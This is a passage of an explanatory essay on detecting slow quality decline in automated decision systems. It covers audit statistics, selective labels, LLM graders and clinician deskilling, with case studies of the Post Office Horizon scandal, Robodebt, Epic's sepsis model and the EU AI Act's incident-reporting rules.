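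Software can count failed requests within seconds, as burn-rate alerts require, but someone has to recheck a claim to learn whether the decision was right. Suppose the second insurer can recheck 200 randomly chosen claims a month. Its reviewers should find about 10 errors if accuracy is at the 95% objective and about 14 if it is 93%, but chance moves the count by about 3 in either direction. A program still at 95% will show 14 or more errors in about one month in eight, and one that has slipped to 93% will show 10 or fewer in about one month in six. Finding 14 errors in 200 is consistent with a true error rate from 3.5% to 10.5%, or a burn rate from 0.7 to 2.1.

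The insurer would also need a different policy for when its error budget runs out. Software teams stop releasing changes, but that won't help the insurer if the claims have changed and the program hasn't. The insurer could send some of the claims back to clerks until the error rate returns to an acceptable level, if it still employs enough clerks who can do the work.

### Finding out which decisions were wrong

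All of this assumes that a reviewer can tell a right decision from a wrong one, but it often takes a long time to find out which it was. In colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, it can take years to learn whether a patient develops a cancer that a better examination would have prevented. Doctors therefore use the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but a laboratory has to confirm each adenoma. Norway's national register uses a quicker measure, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It counts examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, with the doctor estimating the size by eye. Each of these measures is available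 sooner than the one before, but is a less direct measure of whether the examination prevented cancer.

Sometimes a decision can be checked only if it goes one way. When a judge releases a defendant on bail, the court learns whether that person comes back for trial, but it can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. They could see whether released defendants committed crimes, but released defendants aren't a random sample. A judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the file, so that person might have behaved differently from a released defendant with the same record. The sample also depends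 on money, because the judge sets an amount that the defendant then pays or doesn't (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

Lending has the same problem, which D'Amour met while advising a company that made very small loans (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). Suppose loan officers lend to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them default. A program would have lent to 550 of the same people, 25 of whom defaulted, and to 100 people whom the officers refused. The records don't show whether those 100 would have repaid. If all of them had, the program's default rate would have been 25 / 650, or 3.8%. If none had, it would have been 125 / 650, or 19.2%. The officers' rate was 5%, so either could be lower.

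Selective labels can also make a decline look like an improvement. Once the program makes the decisions, the lender might see defaults fall from 5% to 4% while the program refuses more and more applicants who would have repaid.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. One is to compare the algorithm with the most lenient human decision-maker, whose cases reveal the most outcomes. Another, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on, relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Because strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, researchers can learn something from the lenient judges' cases about the people strict judges jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some defendants aren't eligible for bail, so no judge can release them. It proposes relying on the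 experts wherever they consistently agree, which works badly if they share a prejudice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if the human saw information the algorithm lacks, the data may give only a range of possible results. An exact answer requires assumptions, such as that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

A randomised trial does better. D'Amour explains a 2025 paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares people deciding with and without an AI system's advice. Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to advised and unadvised officers. If both groups are large, they contain about the same share of people who would repay. The advised officers lend to 62% of their applicants and the others to 60%, and in each group 3% of all applicants borrow and then default. That leaves 59% who borrow and repay in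 the advised group and 57% in the other. The advised officers must therefore have wrongly refused fewer good applicants, by about 2% of all applicants, although nobody saw what any refused applicant would have done. The method gives only the difference between the groups, though, and for an AI system deciding alone it gives only a range.

### Reviewers and claims that change

Reviewers make mistakes and disagree with one another. Suppose the second insurer's reviewers miss one wrong decision in ten and wrongly condemn 3% of the correct ones. At a true error rate of 5% they will report

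0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.35%

If the true error rate rises to 7%, the reviewers will report 9.1%, which is still a visible rise. But if the true rate stays at 5% and a training course makes the reviewers stricter, so that they mark 5% of the correct decisions as wrong, they will report 9.25%. A manager would see a slightly larger decline than in the first case, although the program had not changed. A second reviewer for each claim would reduce the mistakes but double the cost of review, and the same course may have made both reviewers stricter.

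The mix of cases changes as well. Suppose the program gets 2% of simple claims wrong and 17% of complicated ones. If a fifth of the claims are complicated, the overall error rate is 5%. If the share rises to a third, the error rate is 7%, even though the program is as accurate as before on each kind. In the first two phases of Pedersen and colleagues' trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier growths or cancer, 30% of patients with symptoms and 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. A clinic's detection rate could therefore rise a great deal just because it saw different patients.

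The insurer can correct for this by calculating the error rate for each kind of claim and combining the rates in the proportions of the baseline month. To do so, it needs enough audits of each kind and a record of the feature that changed. If storms start to cause a type of damage that the claim form doesn't mention, the correction will miss it. The reason for the errors also doesn't matter to customers, because two hundred more of them receive a wrong decision each month whether the program got worse or the claims got harder.

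### How many audits it takes

The number of audits needed to distinguish two error rates, p₁ and p₂, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

in each of the two periods. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For error rates of 5% and 7%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

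The insurer would have to recheck 22% of a month's claims. If each takes 20 minutes, that is more than 730 hours of work, or full-time work for four or five people.

If quality starts at 95% and falls by a quarter of a percentage point each month, the difference from the baseline grows. The number of audits needed falls quickly because the formula squares this difference.

| Months since baseline | Error rate | Audits needed in each period |
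|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25% | 122,000 |
| 2 | 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 4 | 6% | 8,200 |
| 8 | 7% | 2,200 |
| 12 | 8% | 1,100 |

A manager who compares each month with the one before would need 122,000 audits a month to detect the decline, 12 times the number of claims. Comparing each quarter with the previous one still takes about 14,000 audits a quarter. With the first month as a fixed baseline, 2,200 audits in that month and 2,200 in the ninth are enough to detect the two-point loss, but by then the program has made about 900 more wrong decisions than it would have at its original error rate.

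The choice of baseline therefore matters more than the size of the audit team. The insurer also has to collect the baseline at launch, because auditors who started in the fifth month would treat a 6% error rate as normal.

### How fast do AI systems get worse?

The quarter-point decline is an invented figure, and there is little good evidence on the real rate of decline. The best-known study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022), is old. It tested four kinds of model on 32 datasets and found that quality fell as the model aged in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models declined gradually, and others failed suddenly after performing well for a long time. Changes in the data didn't fully explain the declines, since some models coped well with data that drifted. But the study measured the errors of conventional prediction models, so its rates can't be applied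 to a language model that reads insurance claims.

Recent work on AI agents mostly concerns a different kind of decline, which happens during one long session. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that performance fell by 39% when a conversation ran over several turns. An agent that starts afresh with each claim wouldn't have that problem. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that tests before launch, which typically run for fewer than 50 turns, catch only 25% of the cases in which agents eventually drift. Its data appear to come from simulated agents, so the figure is weak evidence about deployed ones. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) is more relevant to an insurer. It argues that a system in continuous use changes as its model, instructions and data change, and that one benchmark score can't show this. The AI companies' own postmortems support this argument, but the changes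 they describe were sudden. An insurer has to assume some rate of decline to plan its audits, and nobody yet knows what rate to assume.

### Adding up small signs

Comparing two months wastes the audits in between. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control, uses them all. Suppose the reviewers go back to 200 audits a month, where 10 errors are acceptable and 14 are too many. The insurer keeps a running total, and each month it updates it:

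new total = old total + errors found − 12, or zero if the result is negative

The 12 is halfway between 10 and 14, the average monthly errors at error rates of 5% and 7%. In an average month, the total falls by 2 if the true rate is 5%, which keeps it near zero, and rises by 2 if the rate is 7%. The insurer investigates when the total reaches 8.

With the quarter-point decline, if reviewers found exactly the expected number of errors each month, the total would stay at zero for four months, reach 5 in the eighth and pass 8 in the tenth. In practice, chance would move the alarm by a few months, more often earlier than later. By the tenth month the insurer would have done 2,000 audits, fewer than half of the 4,400 needed for the two-month comparison. If the program never got worse, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every seven years.

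The chart depends heavily on the starting rate. If the program's error rate was actually 6% at launch, the alarm would sound about once a year even if its decisions had not gotten worse. A stricter reviewer would also set off the alarm.

Managers are likely to use a worse method, running an ordinary significance test every month and acting on the first positive result. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated independently for 24 months, has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. According to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the usual industry practice for AI graders is a version of this method in which a program repeats the test on a moving window whenever a new score arrives. On data in which nothing changed, that version raised a false alarm in 75% of trials.

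Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. Li also tried a close relative of the cumulative-sum chart on a small but real change in a grader's scoring. This variant kept false alarms within the limit but caught the change only 8% of the time. Small shifts are hard for any method to detect, and Li has done most of the testing of the betting method so far.

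### Getting correct answers to compare with

The simplest source of correct answers is a second person who decides the same claim without seeing the program's decision. Hiding that decision is important. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist commenting on AI and colonoscopy in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that experts may find it less risky to agree with an AI system than to defend overruling it. If an insurer shows its reviewers the refusal letters, the results will partly reflect how persuasive the letters are.

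Even blind reviewers can be wrong. If a clerk and the program each get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 9.5% of claims. Someone more senior has to settle each disagreement. Nobody will look at the claims that both got wrong, and there will be more of these if the same things mislead the clerk and the program.

The insurer can also plant test cases, much as Google plants records with known outputs. It takes, say, 500 old claims whose right answers its most experienced assessors have agreed on, and runs them through the program every month among the real ones. Because the planted claims never change, a worse score on them must come from the program. If the score holds steady while reviewers find more errors in real claims, then either the claims or the reviewers have changed. But because planted cases stay the same, they can't detect the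 decline the insurer most needs to know about, in which the world changes and the program doesn't keep up. The cases also go out of date when the policy wording changes, and if they leak, a supplier may end up training its next model on them.

### AI systems as graders

A language model can grade all 10,000 decisions for much less than people would charge, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small human sample to correct them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

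error rate = share the grader flags − average of (grader's verdict − human's verdict)

where each verdict is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and the average covers the claims that people have also checked. Suppose the grader flags 8.75% of all decisions. On the human sample, it flags 3.75 points more than the reviewers do. The corrected error rate is 5%.

The correction removes the grader's bias but adds noise, because the human sample is small. The variance is

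p(1 − p) / n + [d − (p − θ)²] / m

where p is the share the grader flags, n the number of decisions it grades, θ the true error rate, d the share of decisions on which grader and human disagree, and m the size of the human sample. The method saves work only if d is small.

If a grader catches 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones, the insurer needs about 1,100 human audits in each period to detect the fall from 95% to 93%, half as many as without a grader. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions, the insurer needs about 3,400 audits, more than if it had no grader. Because only 5% of decisions are wrong, the grader then raises more false flags than true ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version of the method that avoids this problem by adjusting how much weight the grader's verdicts get.

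That paper also notes that most versions assume the choice of items to check doesn't depend on earlier results. An insurer that audits more heavily wherever it has just found errors needs one of the newer versions that allow for this. Some evidence suggests that small human samples are enough for coarser questions. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) ranked AI models using people's answers for only 5% of the items, and its uncertainty ranges covered the truth 89% to 95% of the time on three benchmarks.

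The grader can also change. Its supplier may replace the underlying model without notice, and then a falling score may mean a worse product or a harsher grader. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of items that people have already scored and have the current grader rescore some of them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect those items, so if the grader's scores on them move away from the human ones, the grader has changed. Li tested this with two real changes to the grader. When one version of Google's Gemini was replaced with another, the monitor identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When the grader was given stricter instructions, the monitor did so in 110 of 120 runs.

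If both alarms sound close together, though, Li's rule is always to attribute them to the grader, since a changed grader makes the other alarm untrustworthy. A decline in the product that same week would go unnoticed until somebody recalibrated the grader. Li also found that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while one that tracked each topic separately did. This is another reason for the insurer to track water damage and stolen bicycles separately, even though it leaves fewer audits for each.

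### When the human baseline moves

The insurer could permanently assign a random 5% of claims to clerks instead of the program. Both groups would come from the same month, so a change in the mix of claims would affect them equally. This would also keep the clerks in practice. Collecting 2,200 claims this way would take more than four months, and somebody would have to check both groups. The comparison also assumes that the clerks still work as they did before the insurer adopted the program.

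A study of Polish doctors gives a reason to doubt that. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. After that, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 so that doctors could get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

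Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. With the AI system switched on, the rate was 25.3%.

Whether the AI system helped depends on the baseline. Examinations that used it did 2.9 points better than unaided examinations in the same months and 3.1 points worse than unaided examinations a few months earlier. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, but the contrast is a reason for caution about judging a program against the people who work beside it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups may have already lost some skill.

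The study has serious weaknesses. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centres went from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's collection that the heavier workload could explain the drop and that the study didn't measure other changes in how the centres worked. Osmani also argued that three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. The doctors may just have changed their habits.

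The detailed figures give further reason for caution. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women in the study and by 2.9 points among the 14 men. The men's drop could be due to chance, so a few people may account for most of the effect. The rate fell most at the centre where it started highest, as expected if that centre's autumn rate had been high by chance. Doctors also found no fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. None of this disproves the result, and the rate fell at all four centres. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss of skill only in this study.

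The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, which shares an author with the Polish study, didn't find one. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using an AI system, while using it, and after they stopped using it. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the system and was 36.3% afterwards, but this change nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

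These results are compatible with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so doctors may relax while AI is available and recover once it is withdrawn. The Norwegian trial also used a different measure, and some of its less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a moderate loss, with up to 24% lower odds of finding a polyp.

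Not everybody thinks a loss of unaided skill is bad. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, describe it as skill reallocation, in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention elsewhere. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and to schedule periods of work with the AI off. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the Polish study's researchers said their work was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

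Reallocation may be harmless for a doctor whose AI system is nearly always available, but it still makes human performance a less reliable baseline. Suppose the insurer's clerks got 4% of claims wrong when the program was introduced, and the program gets 6% wrong. Three years later, the clerks handle 5% of the claims, are out of practice, and get 7% wrong. The program now makes fewer errors than they do, though it hasn't improved. If the insurer has kept a few hundred old claims with agreed answers, it can test both the clerks and the program on them to see which has changed.

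## Automated decisions that went wrong for years

Audits and planted test cases help only if an organisation wants the answer and acts on it. British post offices, an Australian welfare agency and American hospitals have all relied on automated procedures that gave bad results for a long time before anyone established this publicly. The questions in each case are when the trouble began, who knew first, what exposed it, how long that took, and which of the practices that make an outage legible was missing.

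### Horizon

Around September 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, had to use it. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each trading period, originally a week, the postmaster had to declare the accounts complete before the next period could begin. If the branch held less than Horizon's figure, the postmaster had to pay the difference.

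Sometimes no money was missing. A High Court judge accepted that in one case a postmaster moved £2,000 from one terminal to another by the usual steps and the sum vanished from the system. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 faults and when each was active, though not all of them affected branch balances. One lasted about five months in 2010. The judge found that another, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, lasted from 2000 to 2010, although the Post Office accepted only the years to 2006. One entry covers faults that earlier repairs had introduced. Horizon worked for most branches on most days and failed now and then, for different reasons, in ways its operator's checks did not catch or its staff did not accept. This was a gray failure rather than a steady decline, and it lasted, in one form or another, for most of two decades.

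Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that the Post Office's Horizon system could show false losses and gains, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. By April 2001, engineers from Royal Mail, then part of the same business as the Post Office, had visited a branch and seen sales appear on the screen that nobody had made. Fujitsu still blamed these sales on operator error, a conclusion the judge called "simply and entirely unsupportable".

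The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), a judgment on 42 convictions, describes data that could have helped settle such disputes. Fujitsu kept a record of every keystroke in every branch and logs of known errors. The Post Office had a contractual right to all of this, but its contract limited how many requests for keystroke records it could make each year. When a defendant, Seema Misra, asked for the data in 2009, staff objected to the cost. In disputes the Post Office relied on summary figures, which the High Court found confusing and sometimes wrong. Fujitsu could also change a branch's records remotely, and the change would look like the postmaster's own work, so even a good log could mislead unless someone checked who had made each entry.

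### How blame hid the fault

Allspaw argues for blameless review because people who fear punishment leave things out. Postmasters had more to fear than Etsy's engineers. Horizon gave them no way to dispute a figure, and when they challenged a shortfall through the helpline, the Post Office still treated it as an undisputed debt. Some paid from their savings or borrowed. Others, who couldn't pay, declared that the branch balanced when it didn't, and the Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting.

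Each of these responses removed a fault from the record. A shortfall that a postmaster had paid looked the same as a real loss, and a false declaration looked like a branch with no problem. Anyone counting disputed shortfalls would have found hardly any, because the software had nowhere to record one. If an organisation classifies every discrepancy as the user's mistake, it will count no software errors, however often the software fails.

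The prosecutions made this worse. Josephine Hamilton pleaded guilty to 14 offences of false accounting. The Post Office dropped a theft charge, for which its own investigator had reported no evidence, on condition that she repay £36,644. It also told her that it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. Hughie Thomas had to accept that Horizon was working perfectly before the Post Office would take his plea. In January 2012, after critical press reports, the company's board asked whether the complaints had merit. Part of the answer was that the business had won every criminal prosecution in which it used Horizon evidence. Those verdicts depended on courts and defendants believing Horizon, so they could not show that the system was reliable.

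An internal Post Office report by Rod Ismay in August 2010 rejected an independent review. Ismay thought people would keep asking questions whatever a review found. He also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, and that any sign of doubt about its own systems would mean halting every prosecution. This reasoning treated the harm a fault could have done as a reason not to look for one.

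That year staff of Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a note about a bug that was affecting about 40 branches. The note was quite a good incident record, because it estimated how many branches the bug affected, described the effect on their accounts and compared the possible repairs and their risks. But nobody had told the branches about the bug, and one risk the note listed was that it could give them "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". Other listed risks were that one repair would show branches that Horizon could lose data, and that another would mean changing a branch's records without telling it.

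In 2013 the Post Office came close to setting up a proper incident process. That July, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising on its prosecutions, found that a Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in witness statements had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them. Clarke advised the Post Office to record all defects in Horizon and complaints about it in a single place, and staff began holding a weekly call. By 2 August, after three calls, he had heard that someone had ordered the minutes of an earlier call destroyed, on the theory that the Post Office would not have to disclose problems it had no written record of. The Court of Appeal found it extraordinary that he had to explain why this was wrong.

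A lawsuit finally exposed Horizon. *Computer Weekly* reported on the problems in 2009, and postmasters formed a campaign group the same year. Second Sight, an accounting firm the Post Office hired in 2012, concluded that in some circumstances Horizon could be flawed from the user's point of view, but the Post Office kept calling it robust. About 555 claimants then sued, and a court with the power to compel documents read the error logs. The judgment came in December 2019, twenty years after the installation began.

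Measuring the damage has taken longer still. In July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry said that the number of people harmed was almost impossible to establish, and counted about 10,000 eligible claimants. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a 2024 law had quashed 611 convictions.

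The full public account is not finished either. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal understood that the inquiry expected to report that year. The inquiry has published one volume of six, on the human harm and compensation. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that the other five would appear together and were "some months away". He must first warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. His finding that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original system could go wrong is already public, but his explanation of the evidence behind it is still to come. Microsoft published a final report on its November outage in eight days, but that report covered only one day and nobody at Microsoft faced public condemnation by name.

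A baseline might have helped. Horizon's rollout took about two years, so the branches still waiting for it could have served as a comparison. If unexplained losses had jumped in branch after branch in the weeks after Horizon arrived, a chart of losses by installation date would have shown it. The chart might still have been misleading, because some branches had previously used a program called Capture, which the advisory firm Kroll concluded in 2024 was probably faulty too. In October 2026 the government announced an investigation into the software that came before Horizon.

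### Robodebt

Horizon's faults were hard to reproduce, but anyone could check the line of arithmetic at fault in Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits.

Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight and reduces it based on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the tax figures with the earnings recipients had reported. Where they differed and the recipient did not supply payslips or other proof, it divided the tax figure evenly across the period and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

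Suppose a worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June while earning nothing. She reports her income correctly throughout. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights she was on benefit, and she receives a bill. The method is accurate only for people whose pay hardly varies, and people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year are unlikely to have steady pay. Officials had previously more often obtained payroll records from employers before raising a debt. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years before.

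The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that in December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that spreading income over a year might not fit the law, which required an assessment of what a person earned in each fortnight. The proposal that went to ministers early in 2015 nevertheless indicated that no change in the law was needed.

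Another warning came from the tribunal that heard welfare appeals. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, and he made four more such rulings that year. The department did not appeal. It applied each ruling only to the person who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't cite them, whereas an appeal would have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone. The department acted like a software team that restores service for each customer who complains but leaves the defective release running.

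Legal advice in 2018 again found against the method, and the Department of Social Services left the advice in draft. The scheme stopped using averages in November 2019, when the government was about to lose a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato and agreed to an order that her debt was invalid. In 2021 Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the settlement of a class action, said the government had claimed A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

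Lawyers and the tribunal had both found the fault in Robodebt, but the department had no rule that obliged it to stop when a check failed, in the way an error budget policy obliges engineers to stop releasing changes. Tracking the quality of its decisions over time would not have helped much, because the averaging rule was about as wrong in 2018 as in 2015. An error rate would also have understated the problem, because even a debt that happened to be the right amount had no lawful proof behind it.

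### The sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, kills quickly, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, sells a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's record every few minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Epic built the model using data from about 405,000 hospital visits in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

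*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The study measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

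At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases:

| | Stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays flagged by the model | 6,971 |
| Flagged stays that did have sepsis | 843 |

Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis (6,971 / 843). Of the 2,552 patients, the model flagged 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the cases where an alert could have made a difference.

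Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Choosing another threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the area under the curve, which covers every threshold. The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures is more likely to come from the two sides using different patients and different definitions of sepsis.

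The study cannot show whether the model had got worse, because the researchers had no earlier measure of its performance on Michigan patients. The model may have performed poorly at Michigan from the day the hospital installed it, hospital practice may have changed since the 2013 to 2015 records used to develop the model, or Epic's figures may have overstated its performance everywhere.

Michigan's hospital switched the sepsis model off in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). Nobody had altered the software, but Covid-19 had filled the wards with feverish patients, and the relation the model had learned between fever and bacterial sepsis no longer held. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals and found that daily alerts rose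 by 43% in the three weeks after the first Covid patients arrived, although the number of patients had fallen by 35%. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient (1.43 / 0.65). Some may have been justified, since severe Covid can itself cause sepsis, but the staff still had to answer them all.

In 2022 Epic released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own records before using it. Local training helps when a model never suited a hospital's patients, but a locally trained model can still become less accurate over time. Another Michigan study, by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), found that the original version scored well across all its predictions, but its area under the curve fell to 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection, it did no better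 than chance. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors were already worried, which makes its warnings of little use to them. In April 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by another company, Prenosis.

### Wrong from the start, or getting worse

| Case | Began | Who knew first | What exposed it | Time until exposure | What was missing |
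|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | Fujitsu staff, before the rollout | a High Court judgment | 20 years | honest attribution and disclosure |
| Robodebt | 2015 | government lawyers, in 2014 | a Federal Court case | over 4 years | a rule for stopping |
| Sepsis model, low accuracy | by December 2018 | unclear | a study by one customer's researchers | at least 2½ years | ground truth and an earlier local measurement |
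| Sepsis model, pandemic | March 2020 | hospital staff | a surge in alerts | weeks | a test for changed patients |

Only the pandemic episode was clearly a decline. Robodebt was already unlawful in its first week. When a procedure is wrong from the start, the organisation needs somebody to compare it with an outside standard, such as a payslip or a statute, and can do this once, before launch. The low accuracy at Michigan and the 10% error rate that the insurer's auditor found in year three cannot be confidently classed as either a decline or a fault present from the start.

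The pandemic is also the best guide to slow degradation, because the cases changed while the procedure stayed the same, which is how the insurer's claims program could go wrong without an update. But in the 24 hospitals, the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. Had the same rise taken five years, the share would have grown by an average of about 1.4% a month, going from 9% to about 9.13% in the first month. The nurses who complained in 2020 would probably have got used to the gradual increase.

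It was also lucky that the error caused a surge in alerts. Covid raised patients' scores, so staff noticed the error as extra work. A disease that lowered septic patients' scores would have produced fewer alerts and less work, and a mixture of both effects could have left the total unchanged. The insurer can easily count its refusals every month, and should, but the count will catch only faults that change the number of refusals. It will miss a fault that leads the insurer to refuse the wrong people in the same numbers.

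Michigan could also switch the model off within days because its doctors and nurses had never stopped looking for sepsis themselves. Postmasters had no other accounts that the Post Office would accept. An insurer that has let most of its clerks go would struggle to stop using its program, even after proving that the program had become worse.

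## Reporting rules for AI incidents, and what they leave out

Lawsuits exposed the failures of Horizon and Robodebt, and one hospital's research revealed the sepsis model's low accuracy. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since written laws that require some AI companies to report failures to an official, much as banks and telephone companies report outages. They mostly had sudden, serious harm in mind, so it is worth checking whether each law would also cover a slow decline.

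Suppose a bank's AI system decides 10,000 loan applications a month. It gets 95% of them right at the start of the year and 93% by the end. The bank makes roughly 1,200 more wrong decisions over the year than it would have at the original rate, and the system never stops or raises an error.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must report any serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the Act's definition, which is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

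- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The bank's system meets the first half of this test. The draft counts a system as malfunctioning when it falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation, and lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. If the documentation gives an accuracy of 95%, a system at 93% is malfunctioning.

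The second half is harder to meet. A refused loan doesn't kill anyone or disrupt infrastructure such as a power grid. The draft accepts that a wrong credit score can indirectly cause harm, but it requires providers to report breaches of fundamental rights only when the interference is significant and large-scale. Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The provider might have to report the 1,200 extra mistakes if most were refusals in one district, but probably not if they were spread evenly across the bank's customers.

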